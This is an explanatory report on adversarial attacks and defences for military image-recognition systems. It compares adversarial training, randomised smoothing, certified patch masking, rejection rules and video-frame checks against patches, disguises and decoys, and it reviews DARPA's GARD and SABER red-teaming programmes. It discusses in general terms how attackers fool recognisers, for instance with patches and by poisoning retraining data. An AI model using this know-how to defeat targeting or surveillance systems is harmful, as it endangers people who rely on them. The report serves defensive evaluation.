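Here θ is the model's parameters, x is a training picture, and y is its correct label. S is the set of perturbations δ the attacker may use, such as all those that change each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low score. The inner part of the formula searches for the most damaging perturbation in S, and the outer part searches for parameters that keep the loss low despite it.

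In practice, the training software alternates between attacking the model and training it. For each picture in a batch, it starts from a random point within the budget and applies projected gradient descent, the repeated version of the gradient-sign attack. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two brightness levels each. The software then adjusts the model to give the altered pictures their correct labels and moves on to the next batch.

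The inner search may miss the worst change, since it only climbs to a nearby peak of the loss. To see how much this matters, the researchers restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The peaks were far apart but very similar in height. The researchers conjectured that any attack based on gradients would therefore do little better, and described their method as a route to "guaranteed" robustness. The experiment is good evidence for the conjecture but does not prove it.

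When large changes to the image were allowed, networks trained on the weaker, one-step attack learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to the stronger, repeated one. Training against the repeated attack also failed for very small networks, which ended up giving every picture the same label.

Their large CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried, in which the attacker had full access to the network. When attackers without access computed the changes against a separate copy given the same adversarial training, accuracy was 64.2%. It was 86.0% when the copy had ordinary training, so an attacker who built on an ordinary public model would have gained almost nothing.

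This protection covers changes within the budget used in training. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply once the changes went slightly over that budget. A printed patch can turn a pixel from black to white, a change of 255 steps rather than 8. Developers could instead define S as a set of patches and train on those, much as RAND retrained its radar detector on scenes with reflectors. The model would then be prepared only for patches like those it trained on.

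### What the training costs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that training against the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. To reach 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, they trained on 300 million synthetic pictures and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated by extrapolation that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

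They also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, however much computing power was used. People in a small study also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures, because about a tenth of the pictures no longer fitted their original labels. For example, a picture that started as a horse might no longer look like one. Flaws in the test therefore account for part of the gap between 90% and 100%.

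RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares models under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the 186 adversarially trained models on it. These were the best scores for attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel value:

| Test pictures | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 of 255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
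| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 of 255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 of 255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model in the survey dates from 2024. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported a higher ImageNet score than any in the survey, 71.0% under the same attacks and budget. They trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion pictures. To reduce the computing needed, they did most of the training on shrunken pictures with a one-step attack, then finished briefly on full-sized pictures with a three-step attack. In a smaller trial, halving the width and height of the pictures in the first stage cut computing by about 75% and accuracy under attack by only two percentage points.

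The ImageNet budget is only four brightness steps, yet even the 71.0% model mislabels more than a quarter of the attacked pictures. The scores are also for classifiers, which do not have to find a truck in a landscape before labeling it.

Adversarial training makes a model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared each of the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models with an ordinary model of the same design and found that accuracy fell by an average of 8.5 percentage points. The adversarially trained models averaged 73.1%, so the ordinary ones averaged about 81.6%.

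Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how many pictures the enemy has altered. Under attack, the 30 trained models averaged 46.7%. If an ordinary model got every attacked picture wrong, a trained one would make fewer errors overall only when more than about 15% of the pictures were attacked:

8.5 ÷ (8.5 + 46.7) ≈ 0.15

Most objects in reconnaissance imagery are probably not part of any deception, so an army that counted all errors equally might do better with the ordinary model. It might prefer the attack-resistant model if it considered missing a disguised launcher far worse than flagging a farm lorry.

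The same training can protect models that connect pictures with text. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-type model on attacked pictures from the start, rather than briefly at the end. They report an improvement of about 20% in robustness on ImageNet over the previous best models of this kind. Their defence is against altered pixels, so there is no particular reason to expect it to protect against a misleading sign, such as one that says "ambulance".

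### Why published defences keep failing

Many defences have looked strong because researchers tested them with weak attacks. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find inputs that the model misclassifies. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing these errors, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, it can make the loss surface so uneven that the attack gets stuck before it reaches a misclassified input, even though such inputs still exist.

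Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that makes copies of a picture at several resolutions, adds noise, and combines the answers from several internal layers of the network, ignoring the most extreme ones. The defence had done well under AutoAttack, and image changes computed to fool it looked like features of the target class, which is often a sign of a robust model.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 100 CIFAR-10 pictures with a budget of 8 brightness steps and strengthened the attack one stage at a time:

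| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed against a version with a simple average as the combining rule | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over the defence's random choices | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The largest drops came from computing the changes against a version with a simpler combining rule and from tuning the finished attack. Such tests are called adaptive because the attacker designs the attack around the particular defence. None of this required a new idea, since averaging over random choices had already made the printed turtle work from many angles.

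A fair test therefore has to assume that the attacker knows the defence and has tried hard to get around it. Zhang and colleagues also describe a way to check the attack itself. The tester rebuilds the model's last layer so that every picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. On the rebuilt model, the attack from the original evaluation succeeded in only 60% of cases, so its failure to fool the real defence was weak evidence of safety.

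Another warning sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, since the white-box attacker knows more about the model and should do better. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found this with TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary and attacked pictures. Training runs that differed only in their random starting points could produce very different results, and in some runs a ten-step gradient attack badly overstated the model's robustness. A good test result from one run therefore may not hold for the next.

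The leaderboard's records deserve some of the same caution. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the CIFAR-10 score from 73.71% to 75.28% and the ImageNet score from 59.56% to 62.12% by adding a step to models that had already undergone adversarial training. Most of each score therefore comes from the original training. The added step replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself. This makes the gradient zero in that range, which is one way to mask gradients. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, so the gain may well be real, but an attacker could also compute changes against the model without the extra step.

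Researchers who attack a defence to test it can make mistakes too. In an early version of Zhang and colleagues' report, a programming error allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The defence's developer discovered the error, and Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked pictures and checking them with a separate program.

All this takes skilled labour, which an army buying a recogniser may not have. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do the work by having them try to break published image defences on their own. If they become good at it, buyers will be able to run adaptive tests more cheaply, and so will opponents who have obtained a copy of the recogniser.

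A defence that fails an adaptive test may still hinder a truck crew trying to fool a model they have never seen. But that protection depends on secrecy and ends when the enemy recovers the software from a crashed drone.

### Averaging over noise

A certified defence proves that no change to a picture within a stated limit can alter the model's answer, so new attacks within that limit cannot defeat it. Randomised smoothing does this for large classifiers. It labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

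Suppose a noisy copy gets the top label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the answer cannot change as long as the total change to the picture is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value in the picture. Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

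If σ is 0.5 and a noisy copy is labelled "truck" 90% of the time and "bus" 10% of the time, then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. In this example, a change of size 0.32 could lower the probability of "truck" to 74% at worst. A change of 0.64 could lower it to 50%, at which point "bus" could be equally likely. No larger radius can be guaranteed for a model if only these probabilities are known.

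A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The certificate covers a change of up to 0.64. If an attacker spreads that change evenly over all the values, each one moves by 0.64 ÷ √150,528 = 0.00165, or 0.42 of a brightness step.

A printed patch far exceeds this limit. If it covers 32 by 32 pixels and changes each of their 3,072 colour values by half the brightness range, the total change is 0.5 × √3,072 = 27.7, about 43 times the certified radius. Certifying against that patch with the same probabilities would require noise with a standard deviation of nearly 22 times the full brightness range, which would make the truck unrecognisable.

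The probabilities are also estimates. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which labels 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. If the software cannot show that the top label has a probability above 50%, it gives no answer. Even if all 100,000 copies had the same label, the remaining uncertainty would limit the radius in this example to about 1.9. At one millisecond per copy, certifying one picture would take 100 seconds.

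*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits smoothing with the first certificates for ImageNet models, which earlier methods could not handle. It also notes that ordinary smoothing certifies only a ball around the picture, with the same limit in every direction, and that researchers have tried to certify other shapes. A ball poorly describes a patch attack, which makes very large changes in one small area and none elsewhere.

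### Finding a patch and covering it

Since a patch is confined to one area, a defender can look for that area and blank it out. Van Etten's patch detector shows that this can work, but the detector can miss patterns unlike those it was trained on. Other methods could look for areas with unusually dense detail. An attacker who knows this can penalize such detail when computing the patch. Du, Woo and others already used such a penalty when computing patches for cars, and the patches remained effective.

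Covering the patch also hides part of the vehicle. Even random colours on a car's roof sharply lowered the detector's precision in Woo and Lee's digital tests. A plain grey mask might lower it less, but the detector would still have to recognise a car without seeing its roof. Developers can prepare a model for this by covering random squares of its training pictures.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) works with any image classifier. Without locating the patch, it moves a mask over the picture so that at least one mask position covers the patch completely, wherever it is.

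Suppose a patch on a truck makes the classifier label it "bus". If the software makes 36 copies of the image, each with a mask in a different position, the classifier might still label 35 of them "bus" and label only the copy whose mask covers the patch "truck". The software then adds a second mask to that copy, trying each position in turn. The patch stays covered, so the classifier returns "truck" every time, and the software accepts that label.

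The patch might instead produce "bus" in only six copies. When the software tries a second mask in different positions on one of these copies, at least one position covers the patch, and the answer changes to "truck". Because the answers disagree, the software rejects "bus" and returns the majority label.

This reasoning holds if the classifier labels the unpatched truck correctly under every possible pair of masks. The proof then covers every pattern of the allowed size and shape, at every position, so *PatchCleanser* doesn't have to be tested against each new one. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test pictures that meet this condition. The classifier's accuracy under a patch attack cannot fall below that figure.

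### How large a patch the proof can cover

A larger patch requires larger masks, and fewer masks must also be larger. *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the minimum mask width as

m = p + s − 1

where p is the width of the largest patch and s is the distance the mask moves between positions, all in pixels. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch covers 2% of the area. Six positions in each direction require steps of 33 pixels and masks 64 pixels wide, each covering 8% of the picture. Three positions in each direction reduce the number of masks from 36 to 9, but each mask must then cover 18%.

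With 36 masks, the classifier must run 36 times on every picture, even one without a patch. Video at 30 frames a second would need 1,080 runs a second, too many for a processor that takes one millisecond per run. Any disagreement among the results adds another round of checks. Certifying a test picture can take 666 runs, one for each single mask and each pair of masks.

*PatchCURE* lets developers apply the masks to values inside the network instead of to the original picture. The early layers then need to run only once, which should save time. The competing aims, listed in the paper's full title, are provable robustness, accuracy on ordinary pictures and speed.

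The outdoor patches covered more than 2% of the picture. Du and colleagues' roof patch was 1.19 metres long. If a 4.5-metre car just fits across the picture, the patch is about 60 pixels long, and 36 masks must each be 87 pixels wide. Two of them can hide 30% of the picture. The car gets a certificate only if the classifier recognises it wherever the two masks are placed.

The basic proof also assumes a single patch, but RAND's Jeep sometimes carried several, and Du and colleagues laid three strips around a car. A computed camouflage pattern over the whole vehicle defeats masking altogether, because a mask large enough to cover the pattern also covers the vehicle.

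### From one label to many boxes

*PatchCleanser* assigns a label to a whole picture, while a targeting system usually needs a box around each vehicle. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified masking to pictures with several labels, such as one that shows both a truck and a bus. A proof for "truck" in such a picture would establish that a patch cannot remove the label, but an analyst would still have to find the truck. For single labels, *PatchDEMUX* still describes *PatchCleanser* as the best certified patch defence, four years after its publication.

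Masking is harder to use with object detectors because the software must match boxes for the same object across the masked copies. To counter a patch that hides a vehicle, the software could keep every box found in any copy, since the vehicle might be detected in the copy where the mask covers the patch. But this rule also keeps the false positives from every copy. If each of 36 copies had an independent 1% chance of a false box, the combined result would contain at least one about 30% of the time. Real errors would overlap, so the rate would probably be lower, though still higher than for a single run.

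The rule suits showing boxes to an analyst better than choosing what a weapon attacks. It protects against missed targets by accepting more false ones, and a decoy would need to fool the detector in only one of the copies.

### Refusing to label an unfamiliar picture

A model can also decline to answer when a picture looks too different from its training data. The simplest rule uses the top score, but softmax gives "truck" the same score whether the logits for "truck", "bus" and "tent" are 2, 1 and 0 or −5, −6 and −7. A better rule uses the overall level of the logits, for instance

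E = ln(e^a + e^b + e^c)

where a, b and c are the three logits. E is 2.4 in the first case and −4.6 in the second. A system that rejected everything below zero would accept the first picture and refuse the second, although their scores are identical.

This could help with zebra stripes, which are supposed to work by making a truck look unlike the training pictures. The crew did not optimize the stripes against the model, so the pattern is not designed to keep the logits high. But a detector can reject only what it has put a box around, so this defense does not help if the stripes push the objectness score below the threshold.

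The effect of a refusal also depends on what the system does next. If it sends the picture to an analyst, the disguise has backfired by drawing attention to the truck. A homing drone that has lost its radio link can only attack or hold off, and if it holds off, the stripes have protected the truck.

Rejection rules have a poor record against computed patterns. An attacker who knows the rule can search for a pattern that lowers the "truck" score while keeping E high. Mądry and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A new rule therefore needs the same adaptive testing as any other defence, since a high detection rate on old attacks is weak evidence that it will detect new ones.

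Refusals also take up analysts' time. If a rule refuses 90% of 20 striped trucks and 5% of 980 other objects, an analyst receives 18 striped trucks and 49 other objects. That might be acceptable, but if new terrain or bad weather raised the 5% rate to 20%, the analyst would receive 196 other objects.

### Comparing video frames

A drone's camera captures a truck in many frames, and a pattern that works from one angle may fail from another. Software can track the truck and raise an alarm if its label keeps changing. Suppose a pattern produces the wrong label in 80% of frames, the detector mislabels an ordinary truck in 5%, and errors in different frames are unrelated. An alarm that goes off when at least two of ten frames disagree with the majority label would catch the pattern 62% of the time and go off for 9% of ordinary trucks.

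Errors in neighbouring frames tend to cluster, however, so ten frames in a third of a second may provide little more information than one. Comparing frames from different distances and angles would be better. RP2, the sticker attack on stop signs, worked well at a distance but mostly failed close up. A system that compared distant and close views would have a good chance of detecting the change.

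Attackers can respond by computing the pattern over more views. The printed turtle was made this way, and the classifier hardly ever labelled it correctly. Its wrong labels varied, however, so a consistency check might still have flagged it. An attacker could then also require the wrong label to stay the same across views. Such a pattern is harder to compute, but a consistency check does not prove that it is impossible.

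Video is more useful against flat decoys. If a drone at a height of 200 metres moves 50 metres sideways, the top of a real six-metre tail fin appears to shift by about 1.5 metres against the concrete, while a fin painted on the ground doesn't shift at all. The software needs accurate data on the camera's movement, and the aircraft must be close enough for the shift to span several pixels. A decoy with a three-dimensional fin can still reproduce the effect.

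### What each defence covers

The table sets each defence against the three deceptions open to a truck's crew.

| Defence | Computed pattern | Disguise | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Resists small changes to image files, and patches if the training included similar ones | Little help unless the training included similar disguises | None |
| Randomised smoothing | Proof against very small changes to image files | None | None |
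| Finding and masking a patch | Works on patches like those the developers expected | Little | None |
| Certified masking | Proof against one patch up to a stated size | Only if the whole disguise fits under a mask | None |
| Rejecting unfamiliar pictures | Weak against an attacker who knows the rule | Possible if the detector still draws a box | May catch a crude one |
| Comparing video frames | Catches patterns that fail from some views | Little | Can expose a flat one |

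The proofs cannot help with a good decoy because they concern only whether altering an image can change the model's answer. The model labels an unaltered picture of a plywood launcher "launcher". If that label stays the same under every pair of masks, the proof applies to the decoy as it does to a real launcher, and guarantees that no small patch will stop the model from labeling it a launcher.

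## DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes and the testing of weapons

Many published defences fail against competent attacks, so an army that buys an image-recognition system needs people who will try hard to fool it. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, launched in 2019, sought better defences and better ways to test them, mostly in the open and without using military systems. Its SABER programme, launched in 2025, is meant to build a red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, and have it test military vehicles and drones under secrecy rules.

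### GARD, 2019 to 2024

When DARPA (2019) announced GARD, it gave the example of a stop sign misclassified as a speed limit sign, and criticised existing defences for protecting only against specific, predefined attacks. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), which invited bids, set three aims: a theory of what makes models vulnerable, defences against whole classes of attack, and a way to test them in realistic scenarios. The work was to last 48 months from December 2019.

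The document excluded attacks on military systems and work on military datasets. It also required the research teams to rely on published attacks rather than invent new ones. Relying on published attacks could have made the tests too easy, although the documentation for Armory, the programme's testbed, lists adaptive attacks among those that evaluators would use.

DARPA scored each defence by how much of the lost accuracy it recovered:

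recovery = (M − P) / (N − P)

Here N is the model's accuracy without an attack, P is its accuracy under attack without a defence, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence. A perfect defence scores 1. For pictures, the target rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.95 in the last. By then, the new defence also had to recover more than three times as much accuracy as an existing one, such as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

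These targets were extremely ambitious. If an attack reduced Mądry's ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% accuracy to zero, a recovery of 0.95 would require 90.4% accuracy under attack, whereas the best score in Bunzel's later survey was 75.28%. Recovering three times as much as Mądry's defence, which kept 45.8%, would require 137%, which is impossible. GARD planned to use larger picture collections and other scenarios, so these are not its own results. The programme page, DARPA's *GARD*, gives no final scores, but it lists four public resources:

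- Armory runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of attacks and defences. IBM had started it before GARD, and the programme extended it.
- APRICOT is a dataset for testing physical patches against object detectors.
- Google's Self-Study repository contains defences that are known to be broken, on which researchers can practise finding faults.

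DARPA (2021) reported that researchers often believed a defence would work against a range of attacks, then found that even minor variations defeated it. This is GARD's clearest published lesson, and the repository of broken defences reflects it.

GARD got closer to physical attacks than most earlier research, but some of its tests were digital. DARPA had planned at least one physical evaluation in each phase. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), however, the seventh evaluation pasted patches digitally into scenes from a driving simulator. The paper describes rebuilding 20 similar scenes so that the simulator could render the patches itself, after which nearby objects and weather changed how the patches looked.

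In March 2024, Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Turek, whose agency sponsored the programme, called its defences "state-of-the-art". The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending.

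IBM and the same office later built a defence version of ART, called HEART, for uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. This gave the Pentagon software for testing its models. None of these accounts names a weapon that uses a GARD defence.

### Why the risks were "largely unknown"

According to Sherman's *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems* (2025), DARPA announced SABER on 29 January 2025. The agency could not tell whether attacks that worked in laboratories would also work in military operations, as its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains.

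DARPA's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), gives two reasons why laboratory results might mislead. Researchers usually don't address how an enemy would obtain the model and deliver the attack. They also tend to test single images, without the changes in viewpoint and light that occur in the field.

DARPA describes the laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve. That is reasonable for a single printed patch, which mud and glare will usually weaken, but less convincing for an enemy who combines methods, for example by stealing a model over a network and then computing a patch against it. Bastian (2025) wrote in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, that no work had yet coupled physical, cyber and electronic attacks with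 attacks on the model. The real risk could therefore be higher or lower than the laboratory results suggest.

Nathaniel Bastian, an army lieutenant colonel who manages the programme, thinks earlier work focused too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists other places to attack, including the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the process of training and installing new versions.

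### Eight week-long experiments

SABER's plan covers 24 months: four to prepare, nine for each of two exercises, and two to finish. Each exercise consists of four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| Its task | Cross terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
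| Red team's aim | Lower its average speed | Make the mission fail |
| Likely sensors | Colour and thermal cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning | Colour camera, probably also thermal |
| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |

The ground exercise mainly tests navigation. If a red team slows the vehicle by making a bush look like a boulder, it will show that machine vision can fail outdoors, but not that a painted truck can escape a targeting system. The drone exercise is closer to the cases in Ukraine, because its missions include strikes and the drone carries on without direct human control. Both exercises leave out generative AI, so they will provide little evidence about vision-language models that read misleading signs.

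DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) includes a prospective bidder's question about whether defeating one sensor would be enough, since each vehicle carried more than one type. The ground vehicle had colour cameras and lidar, and the drone had colour and thermal cameras. DARPA replied that the red team would have to consider effects on several sensors. SABER could therefore test RAND's hope that combining sensors would defeat most attacks.

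The red team may attack physically, for example with a patch printed on glare-resistant material. It may also use cyberattacks, such as copying the model's parameters or slipping altered pictures into the data used for retraining, and electronic attacks, such as interfering with a sensor. Every attack has to work through the AI, so the team may break into the vehicle's computer to change what its model perceives but may not take over the steering directly.

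DARPA also plans to vary how much the red team knows, from white-box access down to "hidden-box" access. The attackers start with general information but no passwords, parameters or hidden entry points. Comparing the same kind of attack with and without full knowledge would show how much secrecy protects a fielded model. RAND could estimate this only with a small classifier and public photographs.

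### How DARPA will score the red team

SABER measures the red team's effectiveness with a single number:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The θ values are weights that add up to one. DARPA wants the score to exceed the first experiment's baseline by 10% at the second experiment, 20% at the third and 40% at the fourth.

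Suppose the three weights are equal and the first attack slows a vehicle from 10 metres a second to 8, so that P is 0.8. If T and C are both 0.6, the score is 1.5 and the target for the last experiment is 2.1. The red team could reach that target by cutting T and C to about 0.31, without slowing the vehicle any further. This would help an attacker, since a cheap, quick attack is easier to use in war, but anyone reading only the combined score could mistake the gain for greater damage.

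In the drone exercise, the numerator and denominator of P both have to be success rates. Bastian's slides list the mission failure rate as the red team's measure. If the evaluators used that rate in the numerator, a more successful attack would get a lower score.

SABER's stated hypothesis is that a red team with the new tools will assess systems better than a team without them. The first experiment in each exercise uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline. By the last experiment, the team will have both the new tools and eight more months of practice on the same vehicle, so a 40% improvement would not show how much the tools contributed. A second team with equal practice but only the old tools would give a fairer comparison.

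### Contracts, but no public results

DARPA told bidders to expect work to begin in early November 2025. On that timetable, the ground exercise would have run from March to November 2026. The known contracts came later. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February. In May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner.

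If the 24 months began with the February award, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the programme would end in January 2028. If they began in May, each date would be three months later. No results from either exercise were public by late 2026, so SABER had not yet added to the public evidence on whether a computed pattern can fool a fielded military system.

### What the Pentagon's weapons directive requires

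GARD and SABER are research programmes and do not approve weapons for use. The Pentagon's testing rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, whose January 2023 version requires realistic tests of whether a weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. Striped paint and plywood launchers are such countermeasures, since crews can make both with ordinary materials. The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead it to attack unintended targets.

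These requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Most weapons that select targets for themselves need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some types, however, and allows this review to be waived for urgent military need. If developers change a weapon's software after its initial operational testing, they must test it again to make sure its critical safety features still work.

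The directive sets no acceptable failure rate and no minimum number of attacks. Testers have to decide which countermeasures are realistic, and Bastian's slides suggest they had little guidance, because the Pentagon had no established phases for testing AI security, no test ground for AI red teams and no guidelines for certifying those teams. An office could follow the directive in good faith and still test a detector only against ordinary camouflage, such as green trucks under nets. SABER's intended users include the Pentagon's operational test office, which could make the programme's methods a standard procedure.

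Britain has a comparable effort, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024 with £8.22 million of initial funding. Its partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the Alan Turing Institute. Its initial funding is of the same order as the two known SABER contracts combined, but the laboratory covers AI and national security in general, while SABER concentrates on repeatedly trying to defeat particular machines outdoors.

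### Testing against an opponent who adapts

If a red team with no inside knowledge repeatedly makes a drone miss its target in a field test, it has shown that at least one attack works outside the laboratory, and it can report the time and cost. Such a result would answer DARPA's complaint that nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings.

Failed attacks, such as those in Shrestha and colleagues' trial on model vehicles, are much weaker evidence than successful ones. More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but only for the patch and conditions tested. An enemy chooses the next attack after learning which ones fail, so the red team's attempts are not a random sample of what the drone will face.

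SABER deals with part of this problem by repeating its experiments, so the red team can use what it learned in one to prepare for the next. DARPA says it will share feedback with the system's owners, but that making their systems more robust is outside the programme and that there will be no back-and-forth between the two sides during the tests. The exercises will therefore show an attacker improving against an opponent who is not required to respond.

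Both sides adapt during a war. If developers update a detector every week, as one expert thought necessary in Ukraine, it will go through about 39 versions during a nine-month exercise. An adversarial patch that works in the third month may be useless by the sixth, or the other way round. Testers could reduce this problem by recording every successful attack and running it against each new version, much as software companies recheck old faults. This would detect known weaknesses that return, but not new ones.

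The defender's reaction time may matter more than the success of any single attack. In their study for RAND, Zhang and colleagues recommended support teams that can quickly detect and respond to attacks on AI systems. SABER's score includes the attacker's time but not the time the defender takes to notice the deception, find its cause and install a fix.

### Publishing weaknesses or protecting them

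GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, argued for openness by comparing the field with cryptography, where public attempts to break systems have made them stronger. The comparison works well for testing methods, because researchers need to know how earlier defences failed, and an army that accepts a supplier's claims without outside scrutiny may buy a defence that has already been shown to fail.

Openness works less well for a particular weapon. A good cipher stays secure when everybody knows the method, because its security depends on a key that users can quickly change, but a recognition model has no such key. If someone publishes a pattern that hides trucks from a drone in service, the enemy needs only a printer and some paint to use it, while the developers have to retrain the model, test it and install it on every drone.

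SABER has much stricter secrecy rules than GARD. Participants in its exercises need a security clearance of "secret" or higher, and researchers must get DARPA's approval before they publish. These rules protect soldiers who depend on the systems, but also spare suppliers and officials embarrassment. Allied armies, legislators and lawyers reviewing similar weapons may never learn that a system failed.

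DARPA could release part of the results, such as the number of attempts, the range of weather and distance, and the success rate at each level of attacker knowledge, while withholding the patterns and the name of the weapon. Outsiders could then judge whether the tests were demanding. Even these figures would help an enemy somewhat. If cheap printed panels defeated a drone in most runs and expensive jamming rarely did, the enemy would know to spend its money on panels.
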